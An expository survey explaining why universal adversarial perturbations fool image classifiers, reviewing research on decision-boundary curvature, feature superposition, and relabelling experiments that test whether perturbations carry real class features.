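Curvature can explain shorter patterns. In a two-dimensional example, the image is at the origin, the boundary passes one unit above it, and the pattern $v$ is a step to the right. The step never reaches the boundary if it is a horizontal line, but can reach it if it bends down on both sides, like the top of a circle around the image. For a circle of radius $R$, this takes a step of length $\sqrt{2R-1}$, which is 3 units for a radius of 5 and about 10 units for a radius of 50. A step of the same length to the left also works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this inward bend positive curvature.

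Each image $x$ has its own two-dimensional slice of input space, spanned by $r(x)$ and $v$. The direction $r(x)$ differs from image to image, but $v$ is always the same. If the boundary bends toward the image in most of these slices, one step along $v$ crosses the boundary for most images, even if their $r(x)$ directions have nothing in common.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every image is one unit away from its boundary, which is only a simplification.
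- Near each image, the label changes everywhere beyond a certain quadratic surface.
- There is an $m$-dimensional subspace in which a random direction has curvature of at least $\kappa$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, for almost every image.

Some pattern in that subspace then changes the labels of at least $1-\delta-\beta$ of all images, with a length of at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

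The first term allows for patterns that point slightly away from the boundary. It shrinks as $m$ grows, because a random direction in a large subspace is nearly perpendicular to any particular $r(x)$. The second term is roughly the sideways distance to the curved boundary. With $\kappa=0.25$, $m=100$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the terms are 0.98 and 2, so a pattern about three times as long as each image's own shortest perturbation would fool at least 85% of images.

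The proof shows that a random pattern from the subspace fools at least this share on average, so at least one pattern must reach it. This also suggests making universal perturbations by finding the subspace and drawing patterns from it at random.

### Drawing patterns from the curved subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 images. They moved 100 training images to their nearest boundaries and, at each boundary point, computed the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the boundary curves. They then averaged the Hessians and kept the directions with the highest positive curvature.

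Random patterns from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length random noise would need to do the same. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random patterns from the subspace of shortest perturbations did worse, so curvature has an effect that the flat model leaves out.

In both LeNet and CaffeNet, the 2017 algorithm's patterns also follow directions along which the decision boundaries curve strongly, although the algorithm does not use curvature. The boundaries are almost flat along random directions. The theory also explains why repeated searches can find nearly perpendicular patterns, since a subspace with many dimensions can contain many of them.

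The experiment tests the theorem's third assumption only loosely. It measured the average curvature for one small network, whereas the theorem requires a minimum curvature near almost every image. Many networks also use ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces, which have no curvature, and joins, where curvature is undefined. Researchers therefore approximate curvature from how the gradient changes over a short step.

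### Class scores along one direction

The theorem explains why labels change but not which labels replace them. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for separate directions for each class. For "frog", they took every image that the network did not label "frog" and used DeepFool to move it to the boundary between its original class and "frog". At each boundary point, they computed the Hessian of the frog logit minus the original class's logit. They then averaged these Hessians and ranked the directions by curvature.

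The two logits are equal at the boundary. If the gap between them has no slope along some direction, moving a distance $s$ in that direction changes the gap by about $\tfrac12hs^2$, where $h$ is the gap's second derivative along it. With $h=0.02$, moving 20 units either way puts "frog" ahead by 4. A direction with a large positive $h$ should therefore lead into the class, one with a large negative $h$ should lead out of it, and one with $h$ near zero should barely change the gap.

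The measurements matched these predictions on four combinations of network and dataset. As Jetley and colleagues added more of a positively curved direction, the target class's logit rose until it was the highest. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and flat ones had no effect over a wide range. In one example, adding mild diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a network label it "frog".

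The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The logit for class $c$ is therefore approximately a sum of two separate parts,

$$L_c(x)\approx G(s)+H(x_\perp),$$

where $s$ is the amount of the direction in the image and $x_\perp$ is everything else. Most photographs contain little of any one such direction, so adding the same stripes raises the frog logit by about the same amount in each. This is a direct reason for one pattern to work on most images. It could also explain the dominant labels of untargeted patterns, since many of the available directions lead to particular classes.

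The curves were also roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes had much the same effect as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign because contrast often reverses in nature. For instance, a black bird and a white bird have opposite contrast against a blue sky. Reversing a finished pattern is therefore a quick and useful check on whether it works through a linear score. In the linear cat-and-dog example, the reversed "dog" pattern pushes every picture toward "cat", so a pattern that leads to the same class whether it is added or subtracted can't be working that way.

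### Classifying images from a few directions

A network could be sensitive to frog stripes without using them to recognise frogs. To find out what the networks use, Jetley and colleagues removed everything from the images except their components along chosen directions. If $Q$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the reduced image is

$$x_Q=QQ^\top x.$$

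With a single direction, the reduced image shows only that stripe pattern, at the strength it had in the photograph. Jetley and colleagues started with a few directions per class and added more until they had restored the full image. In many cases, the networks classified almost as well with a relatively small number of the most curved directions as they did with full images. It hardly mattered whether the curvature was positive or negative. Accuracy was much lower with the flattest directions.

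Accuracy along the most curved directions was almost the same on training and test images. The overall gap between training and test accuracy, the usual sign of overfitting, came from less curved directions. So the directions that make these networks vulnerable are not specific to the training images.

Jetley and colleagues then measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay in the same subspaces, using three attack methods: DeepFool, a one-step gradient attack and the 2017 universal algorithm. The subspaces that preserved the most accuracy also contained the largest share of the perturbations' length. For comparison, a random pattern has only about 18% of its length in a given 100-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

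### Confining attacks to a subspace

A perturbation could lie mostly in a subspace and still depend on the small part outside it to fool the network. Jetley and colleagues therefore restricted DeepFool to one subspace at a time by projecting every gradient onto it.

For this test, they found the directions from DeepFool perturbations instead of curvature. They computed the perturbations for many images and applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the perturbations they account for. The highest-ranked directions preserved accuracy much as the most curved ones had. A subspace can contain the information needed to classify images even if a random pattern drawn from it is a weak attack, so this result need not conflict with the poor results that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got from the subspace of shortest perturbations.

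Attacks confined to subspaces that preserved accuracy needed only small perturbations to fool the network, much smaller than those needed in other subspaces. The perturbation needed was also small when the reduced image still showed a recognisable object.

The comparison is confounded on the digit and CIFAR images, because the subspaces that allowed short perturbations also kept more of the picture. A network will do badly on a nearly blank picture whichever directions it normally uses. A fairer comparison would use subspaces that keep the same amount of the picture but differ in how sensitive the network is to them.

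### Shrinking the images

If attacks and classification use the same directions, discarding some of those directions should lower accuracy and leave the network open to attack along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. They used DeepFool perturbations computed for the network without this resizing. The table gives the fooling ratios for the perturbations at their original strength and at 2, 5 and 10 times that strength.

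| Image side after shrinking | Accuracy | Original strength | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (not shrunk) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 pixels | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

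Shrinking images to 100 pixels seems to prevent more than half of the attacks, but it lowers accuracy by about ten points. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary, so almost any change to the image can reverse the effect. Making the perturbations ten times stronger raised the fooling ratio to 88.30%, though they were still only about 1.5% as long as the average image. Much longer random patterns changed few labels on CaffeNet, so the extra length alone can't account for the result.

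Oddly, heavier shrinking made the perturbations slightly more effective at their original strength. This may be because shrinking itself changes some labels, in which case even the 41.65% overstates the old perturbations' effect. Jetley and colleagues don't report how often shrinking alone changes labels.

The shrinking mainly hampers attackers who don't know about it. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to directions that survive the shrinking, the attack was as effective as before, without stronger perturbations.

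### Shared directions that look meaningless

Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable along the same directions that give them their accuracy. Part of this is true by definition, because if the logits don't change along some direction, neither a photograph nor an attacker can affect the prediction through it. The empirical finding is that the most sensitive directions carry information about the classes of new images. The accuracy on reduced test images is good evidence for this, despite the confound.

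Jetley and colleagues also argue that suppressing the network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. This is convincing for a network that has already been trained. A differently trained network might use other features, and they themselves expect an effective defence to require a more sophisticated use of features.

To people, the directions look like simple stripes and textures with no clear connection to their classes. Jetley and colleagues infer that the networks have a simpler notion of each class than researchers commonly assume. But a single direction doesn't have to mean anything on its own. For example, a photograph of a frog is a sum of many plain wave patterns, none of which looks like a frog. In the confined-attack experiment, whole subspaces did preserve recognisable objects.

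The deer picture is stronger evidence for their interpretation. The stripes alone changed its label to "frog", so the network can assign that label without a frog's other features.

It is less clear that the frog directions help the network recognise frogs in particular, because each subspace combined directions for all the classes. Researchers could test this by removing only the frog directions from the test images. If accuracy fell much more on frogs than on other animals, the directions would be both features of the class and weaknesses of the network. The same test would work for a set of finished patterns aimed at one class, but removing a single pattern might change too little to measure, because it is only one direction among thousands.

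### Features that share dimensions

A direction could also look unrelated to its class because it contains evidence about other things. This is the superposition account of adversarial examples. It treats a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in a network's hidden layer. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. In superposition, the network stores more features than that, so some directions must overlap. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and unit direction $f_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

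$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one input, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, increasing each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack for a simple linear network. The input $x$ lists the evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into $m$ hidden numbers, $h=W_ex$, and computes the logit of class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$. Adding a pattern $v$ changes the gap between target class $t$ and original class $j$ by

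$$(w_t-w_j)^\top W_e\,v.$$

For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when $v$ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by, so

$$v\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_j).$$

Suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two hidden numbers, using the directions $(1,0)$ for cat, $(0,1)$ for dog and $(0.71,-0.71)$ for truck, and computes its logits with the same directions. An input with 0.8 of cat evidence, 0.9 of dog and none of truck gets cat and dog logits of 0.8 and 0.9, so the network correctly predicts "dog". Adding 0.1 of truck evidence changes the hidden numbers, and therefore the cat and dog logits, to about 0.87 and 0.83. The network now predicts "cat", although the input still has more dog evidence than cat evidence. The best pattern for changing the prediction from dog to cat changes the cat, dog and truck evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so it changes the truck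 evidence most.

This differs from Jetley and colleagues' account. The network does respond to the direction, but much of the pattern is evidence about trucks and contains no information about cats. With three hidden numbers and perpendicular directions, truck evidence would not affect the choice between cat and dog.

The formula for $v$ doesn't contain $x$, so the same pattern is best for every dog image in this toy network. To move images from many classes to one target, an attacker could replace $w_j$ with its average over the original classes, much as Gupta and colleagues did in their formula for linearised networks. Deep networks are not linear, and Stevinson and colleagues tested only image-specific attacks on them.

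### Testing interference in toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on this task and attacked them with repeated gradient steps under a norm bound. The attacks closely matched the patterns predicted by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the prediction while leaving the correct label unchanged. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 92% for five classes to 34% for twenty. The 8% error rate with five classes presumably comes from ordinary mistakes and from perturbations that changed the correct label.

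The arrangement of the features also determined whether attacks worked on other networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used toy networks that have to reproduce 100 features after passing them through 20 hidden units, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were rarer, the networks generally stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as how many are stored.

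Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis partly addressed this by training networks on perturbed inputs, with features occurring equally often. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features they stored. In their example, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The toy experiments are therefore good evidence that interference can cause adversarial vulnerability.

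### Testing interference in image networks

Image classifiers give weaker evidence. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the final logits and varied its width. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict its effect on the logits of classes other than the original and the target. They then correlated these predictions with the effects they estimated from the image gradients. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

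| Width of the added layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Transformer accuracy without an attack | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Transformer accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Some of this agreement comes from the network's structure, because any change to the narrow layer affects all the logits through the same class directions, and with only two dimensions there are few ways for the other logits to change. Testing random changes to the layer would show how high the correlation is without an attack.

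The last two rows are more of a problem for the account. The attack overturned about 80% of the transformer's correct predictions at width 2 and 85% at width 10. If compression in this layer were a main cause of vulnerability, the transformer should have been much more robust at the largest width. Interference in this layer seems to affect which other logits an attack changes, but it has little influence on whether the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues therefore say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

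Penalising large weights more heavily can also compress features. When Stevinson and colleagues did this in transformers without the added layer, the number of dimensions that the hidden layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Common training choices can thus produce the same kind of interference, although this correlation has the same built-in component.

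Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition inside ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features in a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. This measure is indirect, because activity that varied in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild.

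They also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. Clean images activated 126 on average, and images attacked with many gradient steps activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks combine many interfering features. However, images attacked with a single step activated only 128, and the autoencoders may respond oddly to activity unlike that of ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

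Two recent papers make it less likely that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into single neurons, a common idea about superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for seemingly mixed neurons in an image classifier. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that language-model neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. These findings don't rule out interference between directions that span many neurons. An ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class logits from 512 numbers, so its class directions cannot all be perpendicular, even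 if each neuron represents only one concept.

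## Testing whether the pattern can teach the class to a new network

A pattern could work by interfering with processing inside one network, even if it contained nothing found in real pictures of the target class. One way to check is to train a second network on perturbed images and test whether it learns to recognise the class in ordinary photographs.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues designed this test for image-specific perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the steps are:

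1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. For each training image, pick one of the ten classes at random as the target.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the trained network assign the image to the target class. Its Euclidean length can be at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "ship".
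5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new training set looks to a person like randomly labeled photographs. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. It also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the score was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

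Because the targets are random, the visible object gives no information about the label. The images labelled "ship" have in common only that their perturbations push the first network toward "ship". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain what would happen if the perturbations exploited only a flaw in that network. Suppose it relies heavily on a faint texture that is no more common in photographs of ships than in other photographs. The attack adds this texture to the images labelled "ship", and the new network learns to use it. The texture is useless on real photographs, so test accuracy stays near 10%. A clearly higher accuracy means the perturbations add something that real photographs of the class also contain.

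A low score is harder to interpret. The perturbations might add both a useful texture and a useless one, and the new network might rely on the useless one because it is easier to detect. The network would then fail the test even though the perturbations contained information about the class.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might merely be distilling the old one, or copying what it does. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is their own hypothesis, and copied features would raise test accuracy only if they were useful on real photographs. Their reply seems right. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the dispute, even researchers who began as sceptics ended up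 replicating and largely extending the findings.

### Leakage of robust features

The new network might be learning from robust features, such as the overall shape of an animal. A small perturbation can't reverse these features, but it can shift them slightly. Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that slight shifts are enough to teach a network something.

Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0. After the attack, it averages 0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on images labelled "dog". A new network can learn from this difference that higher values mean "cat", a rule that works very well on real cats and dogs.

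To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten features, taken from another linear classifier that provably meets a standard of robustness. The new classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues' score for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Measured against that score, leakage could explain at least a quarter of the improvement over guessing. The true share may be larger, since a deep network can use robust features that a linear classifier can't.

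Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that controls for leakage. They replaced the random targets with a fixed shift, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog was labelled "frog". All the images labelled "frog" then showed dogs, so a network that relied on robust features would learn to call dogs frogs and would get almost every ordinary test image wrong.

The new network instead classified 43.7% of test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the shifted label. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, the new network classified only 5.8% correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. Goh's robust features scored 6.8% with shifted labels, worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

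The shifted labels also help with a problem in the definition of a non-robust feature, which a feature can meet even if its fragile part contains no information. Suppose a feature is the sum of an animal's shape, which is informative and robust, and a faint texture that never varies in real photographs. The sum counts as a useful non-robust feature because an attacker can reverse it by adding the texture. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous for a related reason, that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. In the shifted-label test, however, an attack that changed only the texture would leave the shape paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

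### Replacing the perturbations with universal patterns

Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment with universal patterns. They used one pattern for each batch of images because computing a separate one for every image would have taken too much computation. They left out the images on which the universal patterns failed and cut the image-specific training set to the same size. They also kept the old and new labels independent of each other.

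The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. All three tests have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Images and norm bound | Image-specific perturbations | Universal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad ImageNet classes, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten broad ImageNet classes, largest pixel change 8 out of 255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

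The new networks learned something from universal patterns, but much less than from image-specific perturbations. Park and colleagues report that even a ResNet-18 with random, frozen feature layers scores over 30% when only its final classifier is trained. They also report the best score from several training settings, which probably makes all the results slightly too high.

Leakage is a bigger worry when scores are this low. Park and colleagues checked for it in several ways, using the patterns with a cap on each pixel. With shifted labels, a new network scored up to 19.1%, less than the 26.5% with random targets but still well above guessing. Since learning from the visible objects would have led the network to wrong answers, this is good evidence that universal patterns contain some non-robust class signal.

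They also froze the feature layers of networks already trained on ordinary images, and used the images with universal patterns to train only a final linear classifier:

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| The network used to compute the patterns | 36.9% |
| A retrained copy | 35.0% |
| A normally trained VGG-16 | 26.4% |
| An adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

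Park and colleagues conclude that leakage can't account for all of the signal, because robust features reached only 22.3% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for a network trained from scratch. But robust features alone achieved three quarters of that network's improvement over guessing, so leakage could still account for much of the signal.

Another of their experiments makes heavy leakage seem less likely. They took a "bird" pattern computed on a normally trained network and gradually strengthened it. Its success rate rose on that network and on a retrained copy, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. If the pattern had contained faint versions of robust bird features, strengthening it should eventually have affected the robust network too.

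### Sharing a perturbation among more images

The gap between 74.5% and 23.2% could come from the number of images that each perturbation has to work on. Park and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations on groups of different sizes:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

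They used the same training settings throughout this series, which may be why the last score is below the 23.2% in the main experiment. The rise from two images to four suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from eight to 16 is much larger.

One possible explanation is that the images have to share the norm bound. If half of a perturbation's length serves each of two images, each gets a weaker signal. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the length of the image-specific perturbations. The new network scored 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for full-length perturbations shared by two images, so weaker perturbations can still teach a class well. Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation is a different kind of perturbation because it has to interact with different non-robust features in each image.

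Making the images more alike helped only slightly. Accuracy was 23.2% with patterns computed on images from all classes, 23.9% with images from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% with images from one narrower class, such as terriers. The patterns from narrower classes should have done much better if the variety of objects were the main obstacle.

### Memorising the patterns

A new network may also learn little because universal patterns are easy to memorise. If every image labelled "bird" has one of a few fixed patterns on it, the network can predict the label by recognising those patterns, without learning anything that would help with real birds. Image-specific perturbations all differ, so training on them pushes a network more towards learning what they have in common.

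Park and colleagues tried using more distinct universal patterns, and accuracy rose only marginally. That is evidence against memorisation, but not very strong, because their repeated searches produced similar-looking patterns, and a hundred slightly different bird patterns may be almost as easy to memorise as one. Their attempts to make the patterns look more varied didn't help much either.

The results for small groups count against the simplest version of the explanation. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% with groups of 16. At that size, 60 narrower ImageNet classes of roughly 1,300 training images each would need several thousand perturbations, far more than a handful of stamps.

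Two other results fit memorisation better. Park and colleagues mention that networks overfitted the relabelled images unless the training included random crops, flips and similar changes. Frozen features from an ordinary network also scored 36.9%, while a network that learned its own features from scratch scored 26.5%. The patterns seem to contain more class information than a new network learns from them, although the frozen features benefited from earlier training on correctly labelled images.

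A more direct test would repeat the image-specific experiment with a meaningless stamp added to each image, using a different stamp for each label. The perturbations would contain the same class information as before, but the new network would have an easier way to fit the labels. If accuracy fell from 74.5% to around 23%, memorisation alone could explain the poor results for universal patterns.

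### Recognisable patterns teach the least

A new network learns much less from universal patterns than from image-specific perturbations, even though some universal patterns contain shapes that people can recognise, such as a bird's head or the outline of a car. Image-specific perturbations usually look like noise.

The two changes happen at different points, however. In Park and colleagues' tests, accuracy had already dropped sharply at 16 images per pattern, but the patterns became clearly recognisable only at around 64. Something about sharing a pattern therefore reduces what a network learns, even before the pattern shows an obvious object.

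Lack of variety may be part of the reason. A person can recognise a bird in the pattern from its head alone, but a classifier has to recognise birds in many poses, colours and settings. Thousands of separate perturbations could include many weak cues that together cover most of this variety, while a universal pattern repeats the few cues that work on nearly every photograph. A network trained on the universal pattern may therefore learn to detect a faint bird's head but still miss a gull in flight.

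The recognisable parts may also be non-robust. The adversarially trained network did not respond to the "bird" pattern even when Park and colleagues amplified the squares that looked most like birds. They conclude that networks may be fragile partly because they rely on cues that make sense to people but are very faint. If so, whether people can recognise a feature does not determine whether it is robust, and neither property determines how well a new network can learn the class from it.

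### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some successful perturbations contain almost no class signal. Nakkiran made them by attacking one network $f$ while keeping ten retrained copies $f_i$ on the correct label $y$. For target class $t$, the search lowers

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. Adding real ship features to a picture of a dog would push the copies toward "ship" as well, so the second term discourages it. The search has to find something that affects only $f$.

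These perturbations fooled the attacked CIFAR-10 network about 99% of the time but hardly ever worked on a newly trained one. Nakkiran then ran the shifted-label test:

| Perturbations | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cap on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed to fool only one network, cap on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limited Euclidean length | 33.2% | 27.3% |
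| Designed to fool only one network, limited Euclidean length | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With perturbations designed to fool only one network, the new network learned mostly from the visible objects and their wrong labels. Even the ordinary perturbations, which cap the change to each pixel, led to more shifted answers than correct ones. Ilyas and colleagues' finding that a new network can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones therefore depends on the type and size of the perturbation.

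Scores of 2.5% and 2.8% don't quite prove that the class signal was absent, since the visible objects might have masked it. To avoid this problem, Crawford and colleagues also ran the test with random targets. The new network scored 11.3%, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

Nakkiran also built an artificial task in which a network is vulnerable although the data have no obvious non-robust features. The images are almost all black or almost all white, with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its classification of almost any test image. Stopping training after one pass through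 the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs. They argue that fixing bugs won't be enough, because ordinary attacks also exploit features that are useful for classification. Little disagreement remains on this point. Both kinds of perturbation exist, and the search method affects which kind an attacker finds.

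Superposition could produce a mixed result. If features overlap inside a network, as Gorton and Lewis propose, a perturbation toward "cat" may consist partly of evidence for trucks. A new network trained on such images would learn some real features of cats, but it would also learn to treat some features of trucks as evidence for cats. It might then pass the relabelling test overall but mistake an unusual number of trucks for cats. Researchers could check for this by looking at its errors.

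Nobody in this exchange applied Nakkiran's method to universal patterns, although adding the second term to a universal search would be simple. If a strong pattern still fooled one network on most images but did not fool the copies, it would be a clear example of a universal weakness without a class feature.

### How common the bugs are

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks find bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies barely respond, so the perturbation probably exploits a bug. A score of 1 means the copies respond as if someone had replaced the picture with one from the target class.

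For a normally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful image-specific perturbations scoring below 0.1 was:

| Largest pixel change, out of 255 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bugs | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Very weak attacks mostly exploited bugs, and stronger ones almost always changed features that the copies shared. Researchers often allow universal patterns a change of 8 or 10, a range in which image-specific attacks rarely rely on bugs. But this result may not apply to universal patterns, since using one perturbation for many images changes its properties.

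The score could also count a weakness unrelated to the class as a feature, because the copies have the same architecture and training method and might share that weakness.

Better evidence that bugs and features are separate comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still work well after small changes. It removed many of the bugs without making the features more robust. The share of likely bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8% for the weakest attack, but the average perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at a Euclidean length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

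### Removing non-robust features from the data

If non-robust features in the data cause much of the vulnerability, removing them should make normally trained networks less vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training images that reproduced the responses of an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer. A network trained normally on these images classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and 48.2% when they attacked it with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. A network trained normally on the original images classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack.

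Crawford and colleagues found weaker protection when they repeated the experiment and attacked the network with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate. Only about 10% of the successful perturbations looked like bugs. The rest changed features shared by other networks trained on the same images, so those images evidently still contained non-robust features.

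Crawford and colleagues explain that a robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones, and a new network can learn the fragile parts separately. For example, an animal's outline might resist small changes as a whole even though each short stretch of edge does not. This makes it doubtful that anyone can sort an image's contents neatly into robust and non-robust features.

### Learning without labels

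In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues ask whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They point out that a meaningless backdoor trigger can also predict a label perfectly. They think a real feature should help under several kinds of training.

They made new images instead of using the relabelled ones. They changed one image until a normally trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it would to a second image, then gave it the second image's label. The result still looks mostly like the first image. They compared these non-robust images with robust ones made the same way using an adversarially trained network.

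They then trained networks on each set, both with labels and with three methods that don't need them. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden parts, and diffusion removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with labels on the same two kinds of CIFAR-10 images and got similar plain accuracies, 85.4% for robust images and 87.7% for non-robust ones.

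The evidence supports the conclusion that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that they are shortcuts for one kind of training. A method that fills in hidden parts of a picture gains little from learning a faint texture, even if the texture is excellent evidence of the class. When labels are available, these features still help to classify real photographs. So a pattern can contain something a classifier has learned about its classes, though perhaps not enough to call it knowledge of what a bird is.

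### Medical images and unaltered photographs

The relabelling experiment also works on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used five collections of small images, with image-specific perturbations of up to 4 out of 255 per pixel. New networks did better than guessing on all five. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, against 50%.

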